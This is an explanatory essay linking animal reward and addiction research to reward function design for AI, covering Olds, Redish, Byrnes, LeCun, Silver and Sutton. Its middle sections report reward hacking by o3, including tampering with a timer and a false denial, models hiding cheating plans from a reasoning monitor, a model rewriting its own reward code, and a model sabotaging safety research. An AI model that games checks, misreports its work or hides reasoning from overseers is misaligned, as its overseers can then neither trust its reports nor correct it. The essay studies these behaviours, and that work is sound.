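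Olds tested whether rats kept seeking the current because each pulse left something like an itch that the next pulse relieved. He had hungry rats run a maze for the current, with a day's break between sessions, by which time any itch should have faded. Their first run of the day took an average of more than 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. The rats evidently remembered the current and ran to get it.

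Rats also crossed an electrified floor to get brain stimulation, tolerating far stronger shocks than rats running for food after a day without it. In another experiment, rats could eat for only 45 minutes a day. When Olds added a lever for brain stimulation, they almost stopped eating and would have starved if he had let them continue.

### What the human cases show

The psychiatrist Robert Heath put similar electrodes into patients at Tulane University. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment, published in 1963, in which a 35-year-old man used a lever and a button to control electrodes in eight of his brain structures. Heath was trying to cure his best-known patient, a 24-year-old man called B-19, of depression and attraction to men. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times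 in a three-hour session and protested when it ended.

Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, doubt this, noting that Heath never quotes the patient as saying that it felt nice. The current made B-19 want sex and want to press again, but it never brought him to orgasm or replaced sex. A woman treated by other doctors in the 1980s stimulated herself all day at home and neglected her family and her hygiene. She described great thirst and erotic feeling mixed with anxiety.

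If the current produced wanting without liking, a person could press thousands of times without enjoying it. That explanation fits both patients. It also fits rats, since electrodes that make them eat more do not make them show more pleasure at the taste. Still, it rests largely on what two case reports leave out. Heath did report pleasure, although he had a stake in the treatment, and a patient may have felt something that nobody recorded. The safe conclusion is that the number of presses doesn't measure enjoyment.

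### An error that learning cannot cancel

Addictive drugs reach some of the same circuits without a wire. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, while nicotine and heroin do so indirectly. If a burst of dopamine acts as a prediction error, the drug in effect tells the learner that things went better than expected, whatever actually happened. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), turned this into a small change to temporal-difference learning. Leaving out discounting, the new error is:

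δ = the larger of [r + V(new) − V(old) + D] and D

D is the extra dopamine from the drug. When D is zero and the reward is at least as good as expected, this is the ordinary error. The drug raises D above zero, and the error then can't fall below D, however well the animal has learned what to expect.

Suppose a dose and a meal are both worth 1, nothing further follows either, the learning rate is 0.5 and the drug term is 0.2:

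| Time | Error for food | Value of food | Error for drug | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 1.25 |

The value of food levels off at 1, but the value of the drug keeps rising by at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 at every dose because the error can't fall below 0.2. If the drug instead added 0.2 to the ordinary error, with no floor, it would act like a slightly better meal. Its value would settle at 1.2, where an ordinary error of −0.2 would cancel the extra dopamine.

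The model explains why early use can be casual. An alternative reward worth 3 is at first valued well above the drug, and the drug overtakes it only at the 23rd dose. The model also explains why addicts respond to price, but less than other buyers do, since a fixed cost matters less as the drug's value rises. In Redish's simulations, raising the cost by 0.1 cut choices of an ordinary reward by about 15% and choices of the drug by about 8%. Because the drug's value rises with use, paying people to stay off it should work best early on.

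Redish did not believe that the value grows forever. If each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, all the later rises in the example would add up to less than 10, and simulations with such a limit gave similar results. He also predicted that in a trained animal, dopamine would rise at the cue and again at the drug, whereas with food the second response fades. Phillips and colleagues had already found both rises in rats trained with cocaine.

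The other prediction was that cocaine should not show *blocking*. If a tone already predicts food perfectly and the experimenter then adds a light, animals learn little about the light because there is no error left to learn from. With cocaine there should always be an error, so in the example, a light added to the tone should gain 0.1 at every dose.

Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. Rats that had already learned one signal for the drug learned less about a second than rats without that earlier training. The model could still hold if the trained rats ignored the new signal, but that is an extra assumption, and it abandons a prediction that distinguished the model from others. The experiment is strong evidence against the simple version of the model, in which the drug produces an error that makes the animal learn about every cue present.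 It leaves open whether drugs distort learning in some other way.

Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008), in *A unified framework for addiction*, later attributed addiction to vulnerabilities throughout the decision-making process, a much looser claim that is harder to refute. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* goes further and suggests that models built on prediction errors may not match addiction as people experience it.

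### When the surroundings change

Sugar can lead an animal's reward system astray without an electrode or a false prediction error. Suppose an animal's reward equals the sweetness of what it eats, and the fruits around it have sweetness 1, 2 and 3 and nourishment 1, 2 and 3, respectively. By learning to pick the sweetest fruit, the animal also picks the most nourishing. Now add a drink with sweetness 10 and no nourishment beyond a few calories the animal doesn't need. The animal learns to choose the drink and ends up worse fed, and this happens sooner if it learns faster, even though its reward function hasn't changed and its learning works perfectly.

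Biologists call this *evolutionary mismatch*. Chen and Macosko give the example of human drives for rich food, rest and social approval in an environment that now has processed sugar, sedentary entertainment and social media. They also mention caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou arrive at the wrong time. This mismatch differs from the one with sugar because the caribou aren't finding a cleverer way to get reward. With sugar, companies also do some of the searching, since they can try recipes until they find one that people can't stop eating.

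The closest parallel in machine learning is *reward hacking*, getting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward function. The standard example, which Chen and Macosko also use, is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups because this scored more than finishing the race. The program's environment hadn't changed, but its designers had wrongly assumed that a high score always meant good racing.

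Language models exploit their reward signals when they write computer code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to make a program faster. It instead found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, submitted it, and interfered with the timer. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and in 30.4% on another, where it could generally see how the scoring worked. It answered no when METR asked it afterwards whether the user wanted such behaviour.

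So ignorance of the designer's purpose doesn't explain o3's cheating, though it may well explain the boat's. The two rates also show that a single figure for how often a model cheats is of little use, because the rate depends heavily on what the model can see and reach.

### Punishing lies

Punishing the cheating is harder than it sounds, as Byrnes explains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. "Negative reward for lying" looks like a good rule, but in practice it is the same as "negative reward for getting caught lying", which looks like a bad one, because the penalty can only arrive when somebody or something detects the lie.

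Suppose an honest answer earns 0, a lie earns 2, and a lie that the checker catches costs 10. The checker catches 80% of clumsy lies and 5% of careful ones:

- Clumsy lie: 2 − 0.8 × 10 = −6
- Honest answer: 0
- Careful lie: 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5

Training on this reward discourages clumsy lies and encourages careful ones. The developer will probably be pleased with the results. If the agent used to tell 100 lies a day, half of each kind, the checker caught about 42. If it still tells 100 a day but all of them are careful, the checker catches 5, so detected lies have fallen by almost 90%.

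Raising the penalty to 100 makes the careful lie worth −3, so honesty is the better choice. But a lie that the checker catches only 1% of the time is still worth 1, and the agent now has more reason to find it. Improving detection is a better fix than raising penalties, but it also only changes how hard to detect a lie must be to be worth telling.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a real case of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model cheated on coding tasks and often wrote out its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could read it. When they penalised such plans during training, the model learned to stop writing them down but in many cases kept cheating.

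Byrnes is right that the two rules give out identical rewards, but it doesn't follow that every agent trained on them learns to avoid getting caught. Imagine a child whose parents catch every one of its early, unconvincing lies. The child could come to dislike lying or to dislike being caught, and the punishments don't favour either outcome. If it never happens to try a careful lie, it may grow up honest. AI safety researchers disagree sharply about what a learner learns from its rewards, which is a separate question from what the reward function rewards.

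### Does a trained agent want reward?

One view is that an agent trained on reward ends up seeking reward, so it will do what its designers want only while that is the best way to get a high score. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues instead that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came just before it, so the agent ends up with whatever habits and aims this process builds, which need not include wanting reward.

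The T-shaped maze shows the difference if a switch in one corner sets the program's reward to 100. A program that has learned to fetch the larger piece of cheese, worth 2, without ever touching the switch still has an estimate of zero for the switch, so it walks past. If a random move hits the switch once, and the learning rate is 0.5, the estimate jumps to 50 and the program will hardly ever eat cheese again. A program that plans ahead using an accurate model of how its reward is calculated would go to the switch without ever having tried it.

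Turner is therefore right about the first program, and the reward-seeking view is right about the third. The second program started out like the first and accidentally became something close to a reward-seeker. Olds's rats most resemble this second program. They showed no interest in the lever beforehand, began to search eagerly after the first pulse, and later gave up food for it. But people can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and avoid it for that reason, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything that learns from reward seeks reward for its own sake.

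Language models are trained on text about tests, scores and graders before any reinforcement learning starts, so they might aim at a high score without ever having stumbled on the switch. Long training on varied tasks might also favour this aim, because it fits every task while narrower habits fit only some. A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay makes the opposite case, that pre-training gives the model a stock of possible behaviours, reinforcement learning selects among them, and any goals are only weakly implicit in the selected behaviour.

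In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat on, starting with ones that rewarded flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward, which it had never seen in training. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. This is about as close as anyone has come to watching a model seek control of its reward signal unprompted. But the behavior was very rare, and a general habit of cheating would explain it as well as a desire for reward would.

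In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner told a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it did, and trained it on the remaining honest answers with the instruction to cheat removed. Afterwards the model cheated more than before. No cheating answer had been reinforced, so the model can't have learned that cheating is rewarded. Apparently the honest answers still contained thoughts about the tests and how to pass them, and training strengthened those thoughts. Turner's theory predicts this result, but a theory based only on which outcomes get rewarded would not.

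In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training. The model also began to misbehave in ways that brought no reward. For example, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction saying that cheating was acceptable. The model cheated just as much and received the same reward, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

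The two versions of the model had the same reward function and behaved much the same in training, but they turned out differently depending on whether cheating meant breaking a rule or following an instruction. That favours Turner's account of how training works. It is less reassuring about where training ends up, because wanting reward could itself be one of the habits that reward strengthens. A cleaner test would tell a trained model, credibly, that the scoring had changed and now rewarded something its users plainly didn't want. A model that seeks reward should follow the new scoring, while one that acts from habit should carry on as before.

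### What protects animals, and where it fails

Most animals usually don't harm themselves in pursuit of reward. One reason is satiety, which makes more food worth little to an animal that is already full. Some of Olds's rats seem to have become sated even with electrical stimulation of the brain. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed the lever 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. But a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

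Hunger affected pressing at some sites too. One rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, but only at a particular current strength, and the difference vanished when Olds raised the current. Satiety seems to act at certain points in the circuit, so it doesn't suppress signals that enter further along or are strong enough.

Fading pleasure does little to stop a learner from exploiting its own reward signal. Rats kept pressing at the same rate for months. If pleasure fades because the animal learns to expect a reward, then it won't fade for anything that produces dopamine regardless of expectation. Dopamine recordings support this part of Redish's model.

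Competing drives can limit how far a learner exploits its own reward signal. Animals that can choose between cocaine and food take less cocaine when more food is available, and people take less when offered more money instead. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* argues that most rats don't value cocaine very highly. In one common test, each reward requires more lever presses than the last until the rat gives up, and rats will work very hard for cocaine. But cocaine is a stimulant, so it makes rats press more whatever the reward. When the researchers added a ten-minute wait after each reward to let this effect wear off, rats worked much less for cocaine but no less for sweetened water, which left their effort for the two about equal.

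Testing animals in a cage with nothing but a drug lever exaggerates how helpless they are against the drug. But having other rewards available isn't a full defence. Olds's rats nearly starved with food in front of them, and people with families, jobs and plenty to eat still become addicted. The drives for food and drugs also overlap. Chen and Macosko point to early success in treating addiction with drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. A fullness signal can apparently reduce the desire for a drug, but cocaine presumably doesn't trigger that signal the way a meal does.

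A designer can copy some of this by capping each part of an agent's reward. If food, company and rest can each contribute at most 5 points, an agent that learns to fake company gains no more than 5 points from it and still has reason to eat. The cap does nothing if the agent can write directly to the total, much as a rat can stimulate its own hypothalamus through an implanted electrode.

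## Do artificial agents need drives designed into them?

Each drive a designer adds gives an agent another signal to exploit, which is a reason to add as few as possible. Researchers disagree about how many an agent needs. Some expect designers to write drives into the reward function, as evolution did for animals. Others argue that a good planner explores without a drive to explore, that an agent can learn to explore by practising on many similar tasks, or that a language model picks up human motives from its training text.

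### Essential, optional and alien drives

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, Byrnes sorts possible drives into three groups. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a person, that is built like the brain from a learner and a fixed part that supplies its rewards.

| Group | Examples | Does Byrnes expect it in AGI? |
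|---|---|---|
| Essential for intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes |
| Human but optional | Social instincts, hunger, pain, disgust, awe | Only if researchers work out how these drives operate and persuade developers to include them |
| Alien | A drive to increase a bank balance or to invent a better solar cell | Yes, unless someone talks developers out of it |

Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity only early in training. An experienced agent working on a solar cell will look for surprises because it has learned that they lead to better solar cells. A beginner hasn't learned this yet, so it needs a reward for looking. With curiosity alone, though, it might end up studying ever finer patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes therefore suspects that the agent would also need a drive to attend to people, speech or technology, much as newborn babies attend to faces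 and voices.

Byrnes's evidence that social instincts are optional comes from people who have unusual ones. Some sociopaths understand science, language and other people well and carry out elaborate plans. People with autism or schizophrenia have other unusual social instincts, and they too have general intelligence. So intelligence doesn't seem to depend on any particular set of social instincts. Whether an agent could do without them altogether is less clear, because all these people have some. Even sociopaths, Byrnes notes, find it more interesting to manipulate people than toys. All of them also learned to speak from other people.

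An agent without social drives could know exactly what people consider right and not care. Byrnes compares this to being told that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. You would ask why, and no answer would motivate you unless it eventually led to something you already found good or bad. He thinks that in ethics, this sense of good or bad comes from social instincts.

The alien drives worry him most because they are so easy to write. A developer who wants an agent to make money will naturally reward it according to a bank account's balance. This works only until the agent is capable enough to borrow the money or break into the bank's website. A drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants would also belong in this group, but nobody knows how to write one.

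Adam Marblestone, who has worked on both brains and AI, agrees that drives deserve far more attention. He argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which signals to train on. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He concedes that Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. He also concedes that even a complete account of how the brain steers itself might not work for a machine much more capable than a person.

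### LeCun's built-in discomfort

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed an agent design centred on drives. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), one module calculates a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part of this module, the intrinsic cost, measures present discomfort such as damage and cannot be changed by learning. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. The agent imagines several courses of action, estimates the discomfort each will bring, takes the first step of the one with the least, and plans again. In the terms used for the maze, the intrinsic cost is a reward function with its sign reversed, and the critic is a value estimate.

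In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes collects LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost. A robot would feel something like pain when a force overloads it and something like hunger when its battery runs low. New situations, human company, praise and the joy of people nearby would be rewarding, and other people's pain would be unpleasant.

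Byrnes objects that hunger, pain and curiosity all give the robot reasons to escape human control. A hungry robot, for example, would want to be able to recharge without permission. Leaving out these three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because more control also helps an agent whose only goal is to invent a solar cell.

Byrnes argues that many people who get hungry and curious still make excellent colleagues because they also have social drives, which LeCun's paper describes in only a few phrases. He therefore guesses at how a designer might build such drives. People would watch video from the robot and rate each scene out of ten for human interaction, joy, company, praise and pain. The designer would train a network to predict these ratings, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost.

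If the measures are weighted equally, a pleasant lunch might score 8 for interaction, 7 for joy, 9 for company and 2 for praise, minus 1 for pain, for a total of 25. Byrnes imagines a ward where the robot has strapped people to beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they deliriously thank it. That scene could score 40, with 10 on each of the four pleasant measures and 0 for pain. The robot might also discover that films with certain odd textures get extremely high ratings, and watch those instead of helping people.

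This is a strong objection to a frozen network that has seen only ordinary scenes. A modern language model would probably recognise the heroin ward as horrific, so using one as the rater would deal with that example. The general problem would remain, because an agent that plans well is in effect searching for scenes its rater gets wrong.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift. But the designer would have to protect it from the agent as well as from the learning algorithm. Byrnes points out that some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids. In doing so, they put values they have learned ahead of what their brains find rewarding. We applaud this in a person, but if an agent did something similar, its designer could no longer rely on the reward function to predict its behaviour.

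### Rewards measured in the world

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, would take most rewards from outside the agent. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they argue that human raters limit what an agent can achieve, because it cannot learn a strategy whose value the raters don't recognize. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure the effects of an agent's actions. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but ratings from people who ate the cake make a better reward. Exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels could also serve as grounded rewards.

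A general assistant can't pursue one such measurement forever, so Silver and Sutton suggest a network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fit, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction. This is the two-level search for a reward function again, with satisfaction as the objective reward and the combined measurements as the subjective reward. The agent would need few drives of its own, since the user would in effect supply them.

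Byrnes responds in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent could satisfy each of these measurements in ways nobody wants. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, patient encouragement might get the user to walk 8,000 steps a day, but the tracker would record more than 170,000 if a paint shaker jolted it twice a second. An agent that wants good Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

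In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that people would show distress and the system would change its combination of rewards, though he says he doesn't claim to have the answers. Such feedback should catch the paint shaker, because the user will notice that the tracker is gone. It is much less useful against an agent that can hide its actions or pressure the user into giving good ratings. Byrnes also argues that a clever way of choosing among combinations of measurements doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous for a powerful agent to maximise.

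Much of this disagreement is about how capable the agent is. Byrnes accepts that developers can now watch an agent, switch it off and fix its reward, and that this will keep working for some time. He expects it to fail once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. Limiting agents to goals no more than an hour ahead would reduce the danger, but Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months and years.

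### What a perfect planner would do

An agent that could work out the value of every piece of information wouldn't need a reward for curiosity. Suppose a traveller knows a restaurant where dinner is always worth 5. A new place next door has a 20% chance of being worth 8 every night and an 80% chance of being worth 1, and one visit would show which.

On average, the first visit to the new restaurant is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, which is 2.6 less than a visit to the familiar one. Afterwards the traveller can choose the better restaurant every night, which is worth an average of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6, a gain of 0.6 a night.

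| Nights left | Always the familiar restaurant | Try the new one first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 24.8 |
| 6 | 30 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 500 | 556.8 |

The traveller should try the new place if at least six nights are left. The calculation includes no reward for novelty, so a planner designed only to maximise the quality of the dinners would make the same choice.

On a visit of 100 nights, such a planner explores on the first night and then eats the same dinner 99 times. Some writers on AI safety find this troubling. They imagine an agent with one simple goal, such as making paperclips, that does a lot of research at first, does less as the research becomes less useful, and then repeats the best method it has found for as long as it exists. People would hate to live like that. Evolution may have given us boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but we now want variety whether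 or not it leads to anything. On this argument, a designer who wants an agent to want variety too has to build that in deliberately.

Critics correctly reply that any good optimiser will show something like boredom while much of the world remains unexplored, and in a changing world it may always have more to explore. But it would explore only as often as the expected benefit justified, which is different from enjoying variety. A better objection is that many people are content to play the same game or do the same job for decades. The human taste for novelty clearly varies, and a designer would have to decide how much of it to copy.

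Real agents also can't plan as well as the perfect planner, which had to know the 20% chance in advance. A beginner wouldn't know it. The calculation also grows quickly. With ten slot machines that either pay or don't, there are about 69 billion possible records of wins and losses after 20 pulls. Mathematicians have found shortcuts for simple slot machines, but not for most problems an agent would face. A curiosity bonus is a substitute that takes little computation for a calculation the agent can't do, just as the extra reward for each step towards the cheese made up for short-sightedness in the maze.

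That may be why even small brains seem to have such drives built in. Bumblebees, which have about a million neurons, roll small balls around without any reward, as Belikov notes. They probably do this without having worked out how useful the practice will be.

### Learning to explore

A designer might avoid both the bonus and the calculation by letting the agent learn when exploring leads to more reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested this by training a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each action from a record of its recent actions and rewards. The model always took the action with the highest estimate. It got no bonus for novelty and made no deliberately random moves.

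In one task, it chose among three slot machines whose odds stayed the same for a while and then changed. The researchers varied how many rounds, on average, the odds lasted. They scaled the scores so that random choices earned 0 and a player who knew the odds earned 1:

| Average rounds before the odds changed | Usually the best machine, sometimes a random one | Thompson sampling | Trained model |
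|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

Thompson sampling is a standard method of exploring. For each slot machine, the player randomly draws a payout that fits the evidence so far, then picks the machine with the highest draw. An unfamiliar machine sometimes gets the highest draw, so the player tries it.

The model did better than both standard methods when the odds lasted for several rounds. We can learn little about exploration from the last row, because no agent can use what it learns if the odds change every time. Memory had a clearer effect. The model still scored 0.55 with a memory of 64 tokens, but it did no better than chance with 32.

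The researchers also used a grid with holes, where the agent earned more for reaching the goal in fewer steps. The model scored 0.67 when each grid lasted for 30 attempts on average, and 0.12 when they cut its memory from 1,024 tokens to 256. In some runs that failed badly, the agent repeatedly walked into walls, or found one goal by luck and never looked for a nearer one.

Rentschler and Roberts had expected the model to explore only if training gave it credit for rewards in later rounds. With the slot machines, it explored about as well without that credit. Their explanation, which they acknowledge is a guess, is that the model's estimates vary erratically with the exact record in its memory and so act like the random draws in Thompson sampling. On the grid, removing the credit reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so looking ahead seems to help when a task takes several steps.

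The experiment shows that an agent can learn a habit of exploring, but not that it can start exploring without help. All the training data came from random actions, and the researchers also filled the model's memory with random play before each test, so they had in effect done the first round of exploring for the agent. This fits Byrnes's view that a curiosity drive matters most at the beginning, although here random actions were enough.

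A designer can also change what counts as success. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) notes that an agent with only one attempt gains nothing by exploring. The paper's method, ReMax, therefore trains an agent as if it could retry.

Suppose one of two machines gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that machine A is the good one. With a single attempt, it should pick A, for an expected reward of 0.6. If it gets two attempts and keeps the better result, picking A both times still gives an expected reward of 0.6. But if it picks A with 60% probability and B with 40% probability on each attempt, its expected reward rises to 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.76. Variety is worthwhile here because the agent is uncertain about the machines. If it were sure that A was better, it would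 pick A every time.

In tests, this method did better than a standard one that rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. It worked best with a retry setting of about 1.2 to 1.4, slightly more than one attempt. In Craftax, a larger open-ended game, it roughly matched a carefully tuned version of the standard method.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that search for information. The model makes several attempts at a question and can see its earlier ones. The developers can set the reward for early attempts to zero, which removes the incentive to answer quickly while the model is still gathering information. In both methods, the designer still encourages exploration, but through the training procedure rather than by changing the reward function.

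### What language models pick up from text

Language models learn about human motives in a way that has no close parallel in animals. Byrnes points out that pre-training teaches a model to write what it reads, so observing something and doing it become the same skill. A person doesn't learn to skateboard just by watching a skateboarder. They take it up only if they want to, which is more likely if they admire the skateboarder than if they despise them.

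Someone who sees a stranger queuing for ice cream learns where to buy it, and most people also feel that they ought to join the back of the queue. A reinforcement learner without social drives would learn only where to buy the ice cream, and would queue or push in depending on which worked better. A language model was trained on a vast number of descriptions of people queuing, so it will tend to describe or recommend queuing without any reward for doing so.

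Byrnes therefore accepts a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence that it isn't secretly callous, though he wouldn't say the same of the agents that Silver and Sutton propose. He also expects the protection to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The spread of cheating in models trained on coding tasks somewhat supports that worry.

Models can learn some drives from text better than others. A model running on a server that never lacks power can describe hunger convincingly because it has learned what hungry people say and do, but its description doesn't track any shortage of its own. Kindness is easier to learn this way, since a model that reliably behaves kindly already does most of what a user wants from a kind drive. It is still uncertain whether the model would stay kind when kindness conflicts with a reward.

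Asking the model would not settle this. If a model gives up points in a game to avoid something the instructions call painful, it may only be continuing the text with what a person in that position would do. To learn more, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model and test whether it affects behaviour.

### Signals that resemble value and dopamine

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for counterparts of the brain's reward signals inside several small language models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and the researchers call each position in the list a neuron. They used temporal-difference errors to train a small separate network, called a probe, to read one layer and predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. Fewer than 1% of the neurons carried nearly all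 the information the probe used, and the researchers named these "value neurons".

They then switched off 1% of the neurons in a single layer of a model that reinforcement learning had trained to reason. On a set of mathematics problems, it normally got 75.2% right. Across four layers, its average fell to 20.3% without the value neurons, but stayed at 74.6% when the researchers switched off the same number at random. Simple recall of facts was largely unaffected, at least in the one layer where they compared the two:

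| Test | Ability tested | Normal accuracy | Without value neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematical reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recall of facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

To find a counterpart of dopamine, the researchers divided a model's answers into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the answer several times and counted how often it was right. If three in ten attempts succeeded before a paragraph and eight in ten after it, the error for that paragraph was +0.5. A small group of neurons tracked these errors. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step in a problem and dipped when the model made a mistake.

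The signal also helped models solve problems. The researchers had three models each write four versions of every paragraph and continue with the one that a probe of these neurons rated highest. The models solved 72.3% of the problems on average, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random and 67.3% with the best alternative method.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the names. Xu and colleagues call their switching-off experiments preliminary because the neurons they chose may just have unusually large activity, in which case switching them off would disrupt any calculation. The value neurons' activity before a model starts its answer is also only a weak predictor of whether the answer will be right. Given one question that the model will get right and one that it will get wrong, this activity can be used to pick the right one 67% of the time. Using question length alone works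 62% of the time, and for the smallest model it worked better than using the value neurons.

A larger difference from the brain is that a burst of dopamine changes an animal's later behaviour, whereas the language model's connections stay fixed while it answers, so its "dopamine neurons" produce no learning at that moment. Together with the value neurons, they look more like a running estimate of whether the answer is going well. A good problem-solver needs such an estimate and could have one without wanting to succeed. To test for something closer to a drive, researchers could raise the activity of the value neurons whenever the model considers one of two equally good options and see whether it starts to choose that option.

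LeCun writes that agents of his design would inevitably have the equivalent of emotions, with fear arising when the critic predicts a bad outcome. This is a reasonable definition of fear as a mechanism, and by it a chess program has a little fear when it predicts the loss of its queen. But even a clear result about how an agent functions would not establish whether it feels anything, and neither probing the agent nor examining its reward function can settle that question.

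### Have language models made the question obsolete?

Byrnes's case for studying drives assumes that language models will not reach general intelligence. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he gives two examples of what they lack. Unlike people, he writes, language models can't found and run companies. A person can also learn to drive in about a week with very little instruction, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion.

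As of December 2026, agents built on language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The models reached that level through training on text followed by reinforcement learning, without anything like an animal's full set of innate drives. This makes the general premise much harder to defend, though it doesn't refute either example, since writing a proof is a different task from running a company.

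The driving example is not good evidence about drives, because a better reward function would not replace the advantages a learner driver already has. Readers of the essay pointed out that a learner has years of experience of moving around the world, and a visual system that took evolution far longer to develop. Engineers have also spent more than a century adapting cars, roads and signs to human abilities.

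Reward functions still matter despite the success of language models. The more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, the more their behaviour depends on what developers reward. Even if Byrnes is wrong about which kind of AI will reach general intelligence, he could still be right that somebody has to decide what it should find rewarding.

The answer also differs from drive to drive:

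| Animal mechanism | Already in the algorithm? | Learned from data? | Left to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Yes, in temporal-difference learning | Language models also develop signals that track it | How far ahead to look and how fast to learn |
| Need | No | An agent can learn that a low battery leads to failure. Text teaches what hunger is like but creates no shortage | Which quantities to keep steady, and at what level |
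| Aversion | Partly, because negative reward lowers an action's value | Which situations lead to harm | What counts as harm, how much it matters and whether to learn about it separately |
| Adaptation | Partly, where the algorithm subtracts an average from each reward | The average itself | Any aspiration level |
| Boredom | Partly, in rules for exploring and training that allows for retries | When to explore, if tasks recur and the agent remembers them | Exploration at the start of training, and any love of variety for its own sake |
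| Social feeling | No | Language models pick up much kind behaviour from text. An agent that learns only from reward does not | A reward for caring about people, which nobody yet knows how to write reliably |
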